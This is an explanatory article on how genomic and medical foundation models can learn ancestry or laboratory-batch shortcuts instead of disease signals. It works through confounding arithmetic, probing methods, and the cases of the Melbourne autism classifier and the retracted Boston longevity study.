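# Using interpretability to find ancestry and batch-effect shortcuts in genomic and medical foundation models

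## How ancestry or a laboratory batch can stand in for disease

A biomedical foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad, unlabelled biological or medical data and then adapt to many tasks, including predicting disease. Such a model can score well by detecting something other than the disease. The patients in a study may differ from the healthy controls in ancestry, or a different laboratory may have handled their samples, and these differences are often easier to detect than the disease itself. A model uses a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but fails on data where the two are not associated in the same way. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network between input and output, is one way to look for shortcuts before a model is used on patients.

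### What the models take in

The models take different kinds of data. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) lists the molecular models by data type. DNABERT takes DNA sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, as does Evo 2, a much larger model from the Arc Institute. scBERT takes gene expression in single cells, essentially a count of RNA molecules for each gene in each cell. MethylGPT takes methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help to switch genes on and off. Blood also contains cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the bloodstream. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* describes a model that the company Prima Mente trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Other models use digitised tissue slides, X-rays and other scans, or the diagnoses, prescriptions and test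 results in health records, all of which hospitals already store.

All of these inputs carry traces of who the patient is and how the measurement was taken. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues point out that gene expression varies with ancestry in both healthy and cancerous cells. On an X-ray, the trace can be as simple as a metal token that one hospital system uses and others do not. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to tell hospitals apart by cues of this kind.

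Whatever the input, the network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred or several thousand) by which it represents that input internally. Write z for the embedding. To build a disease classifier, researchers commonly leave the large network as it is, compute z for every case and every control, and fit a small model on top. In logistic regression, about the simplest choice, the predicted probability of disease is

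p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p comes out high for cases and low for controls. This takes far fewer labelled patients than training a large network from scratch, which is the attraction of the method. But nothing in the procedure separates a number that tracks a disease process from a number that tracks where the patient's grandparents lived. If a number helps to tell cases from controls, the fit will tend to give it weight.

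Geirhos and colleagues think that more data alone will not solve this problem, because a dataset that is orders of magnitude larger still contains systematic biases, and a network that learns only to tell labels apart will use any feature that separates them.

### Ancestry, race and batch

Several terms in this area overlap, and papers do not always distinguish them. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) defines a person's genetic ancestry as the paths through the family tree by which that person inherited DNA from specific ancestors. Nobody observes those paths directly. Software instead measures genetic similarity, the degree to which two genomes resemble each other, and uses a person's similarity to reference samples to estimate the populations from which their DNA descends. In machine-learning papers, "genetic ancestry" usually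 means this estimate.

Self-reported race, by contrast, is the social category that a person chooses on a form. The National Academies committee calls race a socially constructed designation and recommends that researchers not use it as a proxy for genetic variation or as a basis for assigning ancestry labels. This is partly because, according to the committee, the frequencies of alleles (the alternative forms that DNA can take at a given position) tend to change continuously with geographic distance. They change somewhat faster across oceans and mountains, but those barriers do not correspond to racial groupings. Geneticists once matched cases and controls on self-identified race, hoping to equalise their genetic background, but *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* describes how they have since moved to working with genetic ancestry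 itself. Being able to recover race from a model therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has captured ancestry, or vice versa.

The reporting guideline *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)* defines population stratification as the presence of subgroups that differ in both allele frequencies and disease risk. When cases and controls contain these subgroups in different proportions, an allele can look linked to the disease only because it is more common in one subgroup.

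A batch effect, by contrast, comes from the measurement. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) say that the technician, the reagent lot and even the time of day can shift gene-expression readings. They cite a survey of datasets in which between 32.1% and 99.5% of the variables were associated with the batch. *Revisiting batch effect correction* notes that even identical blood samples can yield substantially different data when a laboratory analyses them in separate runs.

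Ancestry and batch can mislead a prediction when they are confounded with disease. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* defines a confounder as a common cause of two things that makes them appear linked. A sequencing machine does not cause disease, but it can act as a confounder if the study runs most of the patients on one machine and most of the controls on another. If each machine handles the same share of patients and controls, the batch effect adds noise that makes a real difference harder to see, but it does not create a false one. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* makes the same distinction. Confounding is a property of the data, and a model trained on confounded data may or may not learn the shortcut.

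### A worked example

Suppose that a study recruits 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 without it. Population A supplies 800 of the cases and 200 of the controls, and population B supplies the rest. Suppose further that a harmless allele, with no effect on the disease whatever, has a frequency of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. If we count one copy per person to keep the numbers simple, the study will on average contain these carriers:

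| | Cases with the allele | Controls with the allele | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 1 |
| Population B | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 1 |
| Both together | 740 of 1,000 | 260 of 1,000 | about 8.1 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of carrying the allele among cases by the same odds among controls, so 1 means no association. The odds are 9 to 1 for both cases and controls within A, and 1 to 9 for both within B, so the odds ratio is 1 in each. Pooling A and B gives a frequency of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in cases and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in controls. The odds ratio is then (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74), or about 8.1. Recruitment alone produces this association, which would be very large in the genetics of common disease, where typical effects are moderate or small.

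A classifier can score well even if it is given only each person's population and not the allele. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random control, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The case comes from A and the control from B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both come from the same population, which gives a tie, with probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, which would look respectable in many papers on disease prediction. If the cases and controls are matched for ancestry, so that A supplies the same share of each, the AUROC drops to 0.5.

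Frequencies as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1 are unusual in humans. The National Academies stress that very few alleles are very common across one broad region and absent elsewhere. But a model does not need such alleles, because it can add up many weak differences. If 1,000 independent sites each have an allele frequency of 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B, any single site is nearly useless for placing a person. Over all 1,000, the expected totals are 550 and 450, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a cut-off at 500 misplaces only about one person in a thousand. A network that receives a large part of somebody's genome has far more than 1,000 sites to work with.

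Stratification also ties harmless alleles to harmful ones. *Interpreting population and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* gives the formula for two populations that separated recently. Let p₁ and p₂ be the frequencies of a harmless allele in the two populations, and q₁ and q₂ those of an allele that really does raise risk. In a sample with equal numbers from each, the excess with which the two alleles occur together is

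D = ¼ (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

even if they are independent within either population. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, D is 0.04. It vanishes if either difference is zero. That fits the general condition in *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*: a false association needs both the disease risk and the allele frequency to differ between the subgroups.

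Geneticists have long argued about how often population stratification matters in practice, and the evidence is more reassuring than the example might suggest. STREGA cites modelling in which uncorrected stratification had only a small effect in most situations. It also cites pooled analyses of 43 gene–disease associations, from 697 studies, that were consistent across groups of different ethnic origin. This evidence concerns single genetic variants, so it applies only in part to a classifier on top of an embedding, which can combine thousands of them. The hypertension review adds that the effect of stratification grows with sample size.

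The arithmetic is the same if A and B are two sequencing machines. Suppose machine A processed 800 of the cases and 200 of the controls. Suppose also that a technical feature, such as an unusually high share of short DNA fragments, appears in 90% of samples from machine A and 10% of samples from machine B, regardless of whom the sample came from. Every number in the table stays the same. A classifier that detects only the machine still has an AUROC of 0.80, which still falls to 0.5 once each machine has processed the same share of the cases as of the controls.

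### Why a random test split does not reveal the problem

Researchers normally test a model by setting aside a random part of the dataset, training on the rest and measuring performance on the part they set aside. Cross-validation repeats this until every part has served once as the test set. This shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not reveal a shortcut, because a random half of the study above contains about 400 cases and 100 controls from population A, and the rule "A means disease" still scores 0.80.

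Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have passed the first test, and further testing on similar pictures could not have distinguished them. Telling them apart requires data in which the association differs from that in the training data. In a hospital where population A supplies half the cases and half the controls, the population rule scores 0.5. Where the proportions are the reverse of those in training, it scores 0.20,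 well below chance.

Soneson and colleagues measured the same failure for laboratory batches. They took real gene-expression profiles from a clinical trial and divided them at random into two groups, so that no gene truly distinguished the groups. They then added an artificial batch effect and varied how closely batch and group coincided, from not at all to completely. Four standard types of classifier had an error rate of about 50% on independent data at every level of overlap, as expected when the groups don't truly differ. The cross-validated error was roughly accurate when batch and group were unrelated, but it fell further below the true error as the overlap increased, reaching 0% when each group had its own batch.

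Correcting the data beforehand with ComBat, a widely used method that estimates and adjusts for each batch's effect on the average and spread of each gene, did not repair this. Where batch and group partly coincided, some of the batch signal survived because ComBat was set to preserve differences between the groups. Where they coincided completely, ComBat forced each gene to the same average in both batches. A gene that happened to be higher in one group in the training part then had to be lower in that group in the held-out part, so cross-validation made the classifiers look worse than chance. The correction helped only when some genes truly differed between the groups and the overlap with batch was modest. These simulations used small classifiers and no foundation models, but the flaw comes from how the data were assembled, so a larger network trained on the same samples could learn the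 same shortcut.

Data from the same patient or site can also end up in both the training and test sets. In the first experiments in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, both sets could include subjects from the same site, and some subjects had recordings in both. The paper warns that either overlap can bias accuracy upwards. To avoid such overlap, *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging several batches and splitting the mixture at random.

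Another check, which needs no new patients, is to compute the AUROC separately within A and within B. Ancestry is constant inside each group, so a classifier that relies only on ancestry falls to 0.5. The check is impossible if every case comes from A and every control from B, because each group must contain both. It also requires ancestry to have been recorded or to be possible to estimate. In an automated search of 4,719 abstracts of molecular studies, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues found ancestry or ethnicity in 2.7%, and in only 0.7% of those on gene expression. The true rates are probably higher, since the search missed anything reported only in the methods sections, but ancestry clearly often goes unreported. Even when ancestry is recorded, the labels may be too coarse. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of genomic prediction fell roughly in line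 with a person's genetic distance from the training set, even among people with the same ancestry label. A and B are a simplification, since people's ancestry does not usually divide so neatly.

### Encoded, used, spurious

A claim that a model "picks up on ancestry" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the model encodes ancestry, that its disease prediction uses ancestry, or that this use is spurious. Each needs different evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

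To test whether a model encodes ancestry or batch, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's embedding z. If the model receives a person's own DNA, an ancestry probe should be expected to succeed, because 1,000 weak sites together easily separate two populations.

A probe can find ancestry in an embedding even if the classifier doesn't use it to predict disease. Suppose that changing ancestry from A to B shifts the embedding by a vector u. The classifier's score then changes by w·u, where w is its weight vector. If that product is zero, the shift has no effect on the disease prediction. Showing that the classifier uses ancestry therefore requires an intervention. One can change a single aspect of the input (a counterfactual) or switch off part of the network (an ablation) and see whether the prediction changes. Attribution methods, which estimate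 how much each input or internal feature contributed, can suggest where to intervene. So can sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a few active features that researchers can inspect. An estimated contribution is weaker evidence than a prediction that changes when someone removes the feature.

Whether a model's use of ancestry or batch is spurious depends on facts outside the model. A diagnosis that depends on the sequencing machine is wrong in principle, even if the model scores well. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues observe that batch effects lack biological meaning and that analysts typically remove them, whereas differences between subpopulations can matter biologically and should be preserved.

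Ancestry is a harder case because its link with disease may or may not be genetic. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a few conditions, among them prostate cancer and end-stage kidney disease, in which one or a few variants have large effects and very different frequencies between populations. A model that raises its risk estimate with ancestry is then tracking something genetic, but only on average, and would do better to use the variants directly. Most diseases have no such variant. Ancestry also correlates with income, exposure to racism and access to care, so its link with a diagnosis may have nothing to do with DNA. The paper discusses data on African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly correlated with genetic ancestry. For 28 of them, people with greater genetic similarity to African populations were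 more likely to have the diagnosis, a pattern so one-sided that Kleman, Lin and colleagues find it difficult to explain by genes. A model that exploits this pattern may predict diagnoses tolerably well in the health system that produced the data, but it would be mistaken as an account of genetic risk and could fail wherever living conditions or medical care are different.

The natural test for a shortcut is to evaluate the model on a cohort in which ancestry or batch is no longer correlated with the disease, such as matched cases and controls or patients from a new site. A fall in performance suggests a shortcut, but it is harder to interpret when the new patients also differ in ancestry from the old ones. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues cite figures showing that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies but about 16% of the world's population.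 Genetic scores trained on such data lose accuracy as genetic distance from the training population grows. One of several reasons, Kleman and colleagues explain, is that standard genotyping arrays capture causal variants better in some populations than in others. A model with no ancestry shortcut could therefore also lose accuracy in a new population. Matching within one population avoids this problem, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.5 in the worked example is much easier to interpret than a drop between continents.

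Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, has raised the possibility that genomic models use ancestry as a shortcut. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Mark Bissell, a member of technical staff at Goodfire, said that part of the company's life sciences work is finding out whether a genomics model attends to the relevant biology or to "some simpler correlate, like the ancestry of the person that it's looking at". He named no model that relies on ancestry and described no test for it. Goodfire's announcement of its work with the Mayo Clinic lists identifying spurious correlations as one aim of the collaboration but reports none. It also discloses that the clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

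## Earlier disease classifiers that turned out to read ancestry or batch

Both mistakes in the worked example, reading ancestry and reading the machine, have occurred in published research. In 2010, a group at Boston University reported that it could tell from DNA who was likely to live to extreme old age. The group later conceded that a faulty laboratory chip had put false signals into its results. Although long life is not a disease, the study compared cases with controls as a disease study does. In 2012, a group at the University of Melbourne reported that it could tell from DNA who had autism, but other geneticists argued that it had mistaken ancestry for autism.

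Each group fed a list of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter, into a fairly simple formula rather than a large neural network. A critic with the list could look up where in the world each variant is common, or which machines misread it. The numbers in an embedding can't be looked up this way because they aren't labeled with specific SNPs.

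### The autism classifier

Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, usually after a child turns four, and a genetic test could allow earlier diagnosis. Efstratios Skafidas and colleagues in Melbourne reported a formula that combined 237 SNPs and identified autism with more than 70% accuracy. They trained it on 732 people with autism from the Autism Genetic Resource Exchange, an American collection, and 123 controls from a catalogue of human genetic variation.

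The method had three steps. The group first searched for sets of functionally related genes in which cases and controls differed, which left 775 SNPs. It then kept the 237 that differed most clearly. Finally it scored each SNP as 0, 1 or 3, for no copies, one copy or two copies of the rarer allele, and used regression to find a weight for each. A person's score was the weighted sum

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃₇x₂₃₇

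and a score above 3.93 counted as autism.

To account for ancestry, the group assigned each person to the closest of 11 reference populations and trained only on those closest to a sample of Utah residents with northern and western European ancestry. But an American with Polish or Russian grandparents could have been assigned to that sample without closely matching it, because no other reference population was closer.

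On 285 people held out from the same sources, the group reported an accuracy of 85.6%, but 243 of them had autism, so classifying everyone as autistic would have been 85.3% accurate. The independent validation looked more convincing. The formula correctly classified about 71% of 525 children with autism from another American collection, the Simons Simplex Collection, and about 72% of 2,620 controls from a British birth cohort.

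Some geneticists doubted the result from the start. Hughes (2013), in *Slippery SNPs*, noted that larger studies had failed to find common variants that raise the risk of autism. T. Grant Belgard gave further reasons in *Save your money* (2013). Common variants together account for a considerable proportion of autism risk, but each contributes very little, so a few hundred people should not be enough to find them. The Melbourne formula nevertheless put heavy weights on a handful. Belgard also noticed that the study had recruited its cases and controls in different ways and for different reasons. The cases were European Americans of mixed origins, whereas the controls descended from northern and western Europeans.

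Belgard, Jankovic and colleagues (2013) tested this suspicion in *Population structure confounds autism genetic classifier*. The full formula was proprietary, so they used the strongest SNPs, the only ones the Melbourne group had disclosed. These SNPs were equally common in people with and without autism in a new sample, but their frequencies differed markedly between eastern and western Europeans. Belgard and colleagues then rebuilt the score from the 19 disclosed SNPs for which they had data, kept the original cut-off, and applied it to people with autism, people without it, and several general European samples.

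| Group | Share above the autism cut-off |
|---|---|
| People with autism | 28% |
| Controls from the same American collection | 31% |
| Finns | 29% |
| British | 17% |
| Italians | 16% |
| Utah residents of north-west European ancestry | 12% |

The score flagged the Finns, who had not been recruited for a study of autism, as often as it flagged people with the diagnosis. When cases and controls came from the same American collection, the score did not separate them at all. In the terms of the previous section, these results show that the SNPs encode ancestry and also that the score itself varies with it, at least in the 19-SNP version.

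The Melbourne group's own data contained a hint that its formula was reading ancestry. Unaffected siblings of people with autism had an average score of 4.74, which is above the cut-off for autism. The group took the raised scores of relatives as support for a genetic basis, which is possible because siblings share risk variants. But siblings also share their ancestry with the cases and not with the controls, so a formula that read only ancestry would give them high scores too.

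Belgard explains that the independent validation succeeded because it repeated the original design with new people. The cases were again a diverse group of European Americans and the controls were British, so ancestry was still associated with diagnosis, and a formula that had learned to tell eastern from western European ancestry would pass.

The 19-SNP test does not explain all of the original result. Its score flagged 28% of cases and 17% of British controls, so it was right for 28% of cases and 83% of controls, an average of about 56%. The Melbourne validation reached about 71%. The remaining 15 points could have come from ancestry differences spread over the other SNPs, from some technical difference between the collections, or from autism. Belgard and colleagues allowed that the undisclosed SNPs might contain some true signal.

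In its reply, the Melbourne group finally listed all 237 SNPs. It accepted that ancestry could matter when a score used only a few of them, but calculated that ancestry contributed less than 6% of the total difference in score when the full set was used. It also reported that a retrained version of the classifier correctly classified 82% of Finns, 78% of British people and 67% of Spaniards as not autistic, and that accuracy was 66% across its pooled European samples.

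This defence is weaker than it looks because the cases still came from the two American autism collections and the controls from general population samples, so the test could have mistaken differences between these sources for signs of autism. The spread of 15 percentage points between Finns and Spaniards, none of whom had been selected for autism, is not negligible either. Even if the signal were real, the test would have had limited use. In its reply, the group conceded that with autism in one of every 88 people, only 2.8% of those who tested positive would have the condition, and it no longer thought the test suitable for general screening.

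Most geneticists considered the matter settled after a test in a much larger dataset. In *Response to 'Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder'*, Robinson, Howrigan and colleagues (2013) tested the 30 disclosed SNPs in more than 5,000 people with autism from the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium and as many controls. According to Hughes, they found no association with autism for any SNP alone or for the 30 combined. The blog Questioning Answers (2013) quotes them as concluding that the classifier "cannot be used in a general way to predict ASDs" (autism spectrum disorders).

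Ancestry may not have been the autism classifier's only confounder. In a second reply, *Response to Robinson et al*, Skafidas, Testa and colleagues (2015) summarise the criticism of their work as population stratification and differences in call rates between platforms. A call rate is the share of readings that a genotyping machine can turn into a definite genotype. If it differs between the machines used for cases and for controls, the missing readings can help identify the cases. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on batch effects as well as ancestry, and the published exchange does not establish how much each contributed.

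Autism research has since moved further from the idea of a short list of predictive SNPs. *Prenatal genomics and autism*, a later review, says that common variants together carry a substantial share of the population's liability but are individually uninformative. It also notes that none of the hundreds of implicated genes accounts for a large proportion of cases.

### The longevity signature

Paola Sebastiani, Thomas Perls and colleagues in Boston avoided the main mistake of the autism study by matching their controls to the centenarians for genetic background. They published their results in *Science* in July 2010. Using data from 801 very old people and 926 controls, they built a model of 150 SNPs. In a separate group of 254 very old people and 341 controls, the model distinguished the very old people from the controls with 77% accuracy.

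Specialists were sceptical within days. Genetic Future's *Serious flaws revealed in "longevity genes" study* (2010), a blog post by the geneticist Daniel MacArthur, lists their objections. Individual SNPs had very large effects, and no one had come near 77% accuracy for a complex trait. The variants also had no known link with protection against common diseases, although people reach 100 largely by avoiding or surviving those diseases.

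One warning sign in the longevity study was its Manhattan plot, where the highest dots stood alone. Each dot in such a plot is a SNP, placed by its position along the chromosomes, and its height shows the strength of the association. A true association appears as a tower of dots, because people inherit DNA in long stretches and SNPs near a causal variant tend to vary with it. MacArthur took the isolated dots as characteristic of genotyping error, since a chip that misreads one SNP does not usually misread its neighbours.

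The likely cause was a genotyping chip called the Illumina 610-Quad. Genotyping chips measure the brightness of fluorescent markers, and software estimates the genotype from that noisy signal. The Boston group had run its centenarians on a mixture of two chips and had taken most of its controls from a database of people whom other laboratories had already genotyped. In Scientific American's *Significant faults in "longevity genes" study surface*, Kári Stefánsson, the head of deCODE Genetics, said that at certain SNPs the 610-Quad detected the rarer allele but missed the more common one even when it was present.

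A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that 4% of people carry two copies of a rare allele and 32% carry one copy, and that the faulty chip reports everyone with one copy as having two. If 10% of the centenarians went through that chip and none of the controls did, the apparent share with two copies is

0.04 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.072

among centenarians, against 0.04 among controls. The odds ratio is about 1.9, with no real difference between the groups. A minority of the samples is enough, and this is less obvious than the case in which each group has its own machine.

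The calculation also works in reverse, so dividing the excess of 0.032 by 0.32 gives the 10% of centenarians who were tested on the faulty chip. Stefánsson made a similar estimate from two of the published SNPs, before the Boston group had disclosed how many people it had tested on which chip. His answer was about 8% according to Genetic Future, which follows a report in *Newsweek*, and 10% according to CARP's *Scientists Criticize Study on Genetics of Old Age* (2010). Sebastiani then reported that the actual number was 108 of the 1,055 very old people in the two groups together, or just over 10%. On either account, Stefánsson had inferred an undisclosed detail of the laboratory work from what the study presented as genes for long life, which is strong, direct evidence that the associations carried a batch effect.

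It was less clear how many of the study's findings the problem affected. Sebastiani told reporters that it should be limited to the top two SNPs and would not change the conclusions. Stefánsson thought it accounted for most of the 33 variants the study had found and replicated. Critics also named different pairs of faulty SNPs. In The Scientist's *Longevity debate*, the geneticist David Goldstein identifies them as rs1036819 and rs9576827 and says his own data showed the same errors. Stefánsson named rs1036819 and rs1455311.

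These three SNPs ranked first, second and fourth in the Boston model, which added SNPs in order of statistical strength. The third was rs2075650, near the gene *APOE*, which geneticists already knew to be associated with lifespan. In the Boston group's own example, the model used the first three SNPs to predict a 35% chance of exceptional longevity for a person who had died at 106. Adding rs1455311 raised the prediction to almost 65%, because the person had two copies of an allele that was rare among controls. The 610-Quad chip tended to report this genotype wrongly. It may or may not have misread this person's sample, but the model had learned to count the genotype as evidence of long life.

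The Boston group had replaced its controls with 867 people from a study of Parkinson's disease and found that all of the associations held. It had also compared allele frequencies across its sources of controls and seen no sign of laboratory bias. Both checks tested only the choice of controls, so neither could have revealed the misreadings if they were mostly among the centenarians. Matching for ancestry could not have helped either. The replication cohort, which had produced the 77% figure, had been genotyped on a similar mixture of chips. According to MacArthur, re-testing the important SNPs with a different technology, a routine practice in the field, would have helped.

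The group did this after the criticism. It then submitted corrected data to *Science*, but the editors decided after peer review that the new data fell short of the journal's standards, according to Alzforum's *Research Brief* on the retraction. The authors retracted the paper in July 2011. In their notice, which PLOS's *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity Revisited* (2012) reproduces, they attributed false-positive SNPs to technical errors in the 610 array and inadequate quality control, but maintained that the main findings still stood. *Science* said it had found no misconduct, according to Scientific American's *Retracted*.

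Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues published a corrected study, *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, in January 2012. They applied stricter quality control and had an independent laboratory re-test the 28 leading SNPs, with 99.7% agreement. Their new model, which used 281 SNPs, correctly identified 89% of centenarians and 89% of controls in the data used to build it. In almost the same replication cohort as before, it correctly identified 60% of the very old and 58% of the controls.

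Guessing would give 50%, so the margin over guessing fell from 27 points to about 9. The chip did not necessarily cause all of that drop, because the group had also rebuilt the model, and Perls acknowledged that strict quality control removes some true associations along with the false ones. Sebastiani and colleagues also reported that the share of correctly identified cases rose to 85% among those who had lived beyond 105, which they regarded as consistent with a stronger genetic influence at the most extreme ages.

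In Alzforum's *Research Brief* on the republished paper, David Hinds of the genetic testing company 23andMe says that he and his colleagues could not replicate the 281-SNP model among their own customers. The neurogeneticist John Hardy calls the new data reliable but too few, and accepts only the association with *APOE* as certain. The *APOE* SNP was also the only one to pass the usual threshold for a genome-wide study. *Meta-analysis of genetic variants associated with human exceptional longevity*, a later paper by members of the same group, acknowledges that the other 280 associations could be false positives. Yet removing the *APOE* SNP from the corrected model lowered its accuracy by only 1%, so nearly all of the model's apparent predictive power came from the uncertain SNPs.

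### How the critics found the errors

In both cases, the critics started with what they knew about the trait rather than with the data, and the reported accuracy seemed too high for that trait. They then checked the study design to see who had recruited the controls and which chip each sample had been run on. The autism classifier's paper included this information, but some of it was missing for the longevity study, so Stefánsson had to infer it.

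Inspecting the features then narrowed a general suspicion to particular SNPs. Geneticists who used the same chip recognised the SNPs behind the isolated dots on the Manhattan plot. In the autism study, the frequencies of the strongest SNPs varied across Europe. Because a variant can differ between populations and also raise the risk of a disease, Belgard and colleagues needed two further findings. The difference between cases and controls disappeared within one American collection, and Finns had high scores that were unconnected to autism.

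Inspection was less useful for deciding how much of a result would hold up. Finding three suspicious SNPs among the 150 used for longevity did not show what the other 147 contributed. With 19 of the 237 autism SNPs in question, the Melbourne group could still argue that the rest carried a real signal. Only new measurements could narrow that down, which meant stricter quality control and re-testing for longevity, and thousands of additional cases and controls for autism.

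Both original studies validated their models on people who were not in the training data, and both models passed because each validation set had the same flaw as its training set. The problem showed up in datasets where the association between diagnosis and ancestry, or between case status and chip, was different or absent.

### How common such failures are

We can't estimate from these two cases how often disease classifiers rely on such shortcuts. Both became known because the claims were startling, the press covered them, and experts in the same field had the data and the motive to check. A shortcut that raised a model's accuracy from 62% to 66% would have attracted no such attention and might never be found. On the other hand, published criticism also leaves out the researchers who avoid these errors. Peter Kraft, a biostatistician at Harvard, told Scientific American at the time of the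 longevity retraction that most teams knew about the differences between platforms and took steps to filter out the resulting errors.

Estimating how often disease classifiers rely on ancestry or batch would require sampling published classifiers, whether or not anyone had criticized them, and re-testing each on data in which ancestry and batch are not correlated with the diagnosis. Researchers would have to release their models and the details of their samples. Belgard and colleagues could use only 30 of the 237 SNPs because the Melbourne group had not released the other 207, and the number of centenarians tested on the faulty chip became public only after reporters asked for it.

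## Probing models for ancestry and race

Researchers can fit a probe to test whether the numbers in an embedding together predict ancestry, even if no single number corresponds to it. They cannot look up those numbers as critics looked up the autism classifier's SNPs. Fitting a probe is a natural first step in looking for an ancestry shortcut because it needs only embeddings and ancestry labels.

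### How to fit a probe and check it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a DNA model encodes which of two populations, A or B, a person comes from. They freeze the model's weights and run each person's sequence through the model, which produces a list of numbers for each letter or short run of letters. Researchers often average these lists to get one embedding per sequence, as Feng and colleagues did in a benchmark described in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026).

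The probe is usually a logistic regression, like the disease classifier, but with its own weights v. Researchers fit these weights to the ancestry labels of some of the people, then measure how accurately the probe predicts the ancestry of the others. They prefer a linear probe because it can learn little by itself. A large network used as a probe might predict ancestry by combining scattered information that the model never combined, and its accuracy would then reflect its own learning as much as the model's.

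A high probe score means little until researchers compare it with scores on two kinds of control labels. In the simpler test, they shuffle the ancestry labels among the people and refit the probe, which should then score about 0.5 on held-out people. In the stricter test, they give every member of a family the same random label and put relatives on both sides of the split. If the probe can predict those labels, it has learned to recognise families, and it may be doing the same when it appears to recognise ancestry.

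The other comparison is with a probe on the raw input. The model computes z from the input x, so z cannot contain more information about ancestry than x does:

I(ancestry; z) ≤ I(ancestry; x)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the earlier worked example, counting alleles at 1,000 weakly informative sites was enough to identify the ancestry of all but about one person in a thousand. A probe on real allele counts will therefore often be nearly perfect, and an equally good probe on the embedding shows only that the embedding retains ancestry information. If the embedding probe reaches the same score with training data from far fewer people, the model has made that information easier to extract. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is another useful baseline, since some information survives a pass through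 almost any network.

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) is an example of careful controls, although it concerns bacteria. It tests whether Evo 2 represents how closely species are related. Any model would produce similar embeddings for two species with nearly identical genes, so the researchers drew stretches of 4,000 DNA bases at random, separately for each of more than 2,400 species, and averaged the model's internal values over each species. They then fitted a 10-dimensional projection in which the similarity between two species tracked their distance on the evolutionary tree. The correlation was 0.98, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree left out of the fitting.

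They also found that a separate model given only the frequencies of combinations of up to four DNA letters could predict a species' position in the 10 dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Much of what Evo 2 encodes about species is therefore available from simple letter counts. Bacterial species differ in the overall composition of their DNA, such as the share of G and C, whereas human populations differ mainly in how common particular alleles are. A model could therefore place every bacterium correctly and still be unable to distinguish Finnish from Italian ancestry.

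### A successful probe does not show use

The first section explained that a classifier ignores ancestry if w·u is zero, where w holds the classifier's weights and u is the shift in the embedding between populations. It is tempting to compare w with the probe's weights v instead, since the probe seems to have found the "ancestry direction". This can give the wrong answer. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers,

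z₁ = a + n and z₂ = n

where a is 1 for people from A and 0 for people from B, and n is some unrelated property of the sequence. A probe can recover ancestry exactly by computing z₁ − z₂, so v = (1, −1). A disease classifier with weights (1, 1) computes a + 2n. Its score is higher by 1 for people from A, although its weights have a product of zero with v. A classifier with weights (0, 1) computes n and ignores ancestry entirely, but its product with v is −1. The shift u is (1, 0) here, and multiplying it by each set of weights gives the right answer both times.

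Within one network, the layer that best predicts an outcome on its own can differ from the layer a classifier depends on most. *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, by Cho, Kim and Kim, examined 8,008 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database of laboratory reports on whether variants cause disease. The study measured how far each variant moved the internal values at every layer of two DNA models, Evo 2 and the Nucleotide Transformer. In both models, the distance at a middle layer best predicted disease. When a classifier received the distances from all layers, leaving out one layer at a time showed that it depended most on a deep layer in Evo 2 and a fairly shallow one in the Nucleotide Transformer. One possible reason is that neighbouring layers carry the same information, so the classifier loses little when one is removed. The study concerned harmful variants, but a layer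 where a probe easily detects ancestry could be just as dispensable.

### Ancestry in a person's own DNA

A DNA model can encode a person's ancestry only if it receives that person's sequence. Many applications instead take the reference genome, a standard human sequence, change a single letter and use the model to predict the effect. That input contains no information about anyone's ancestry beyond what the changed letter implies.

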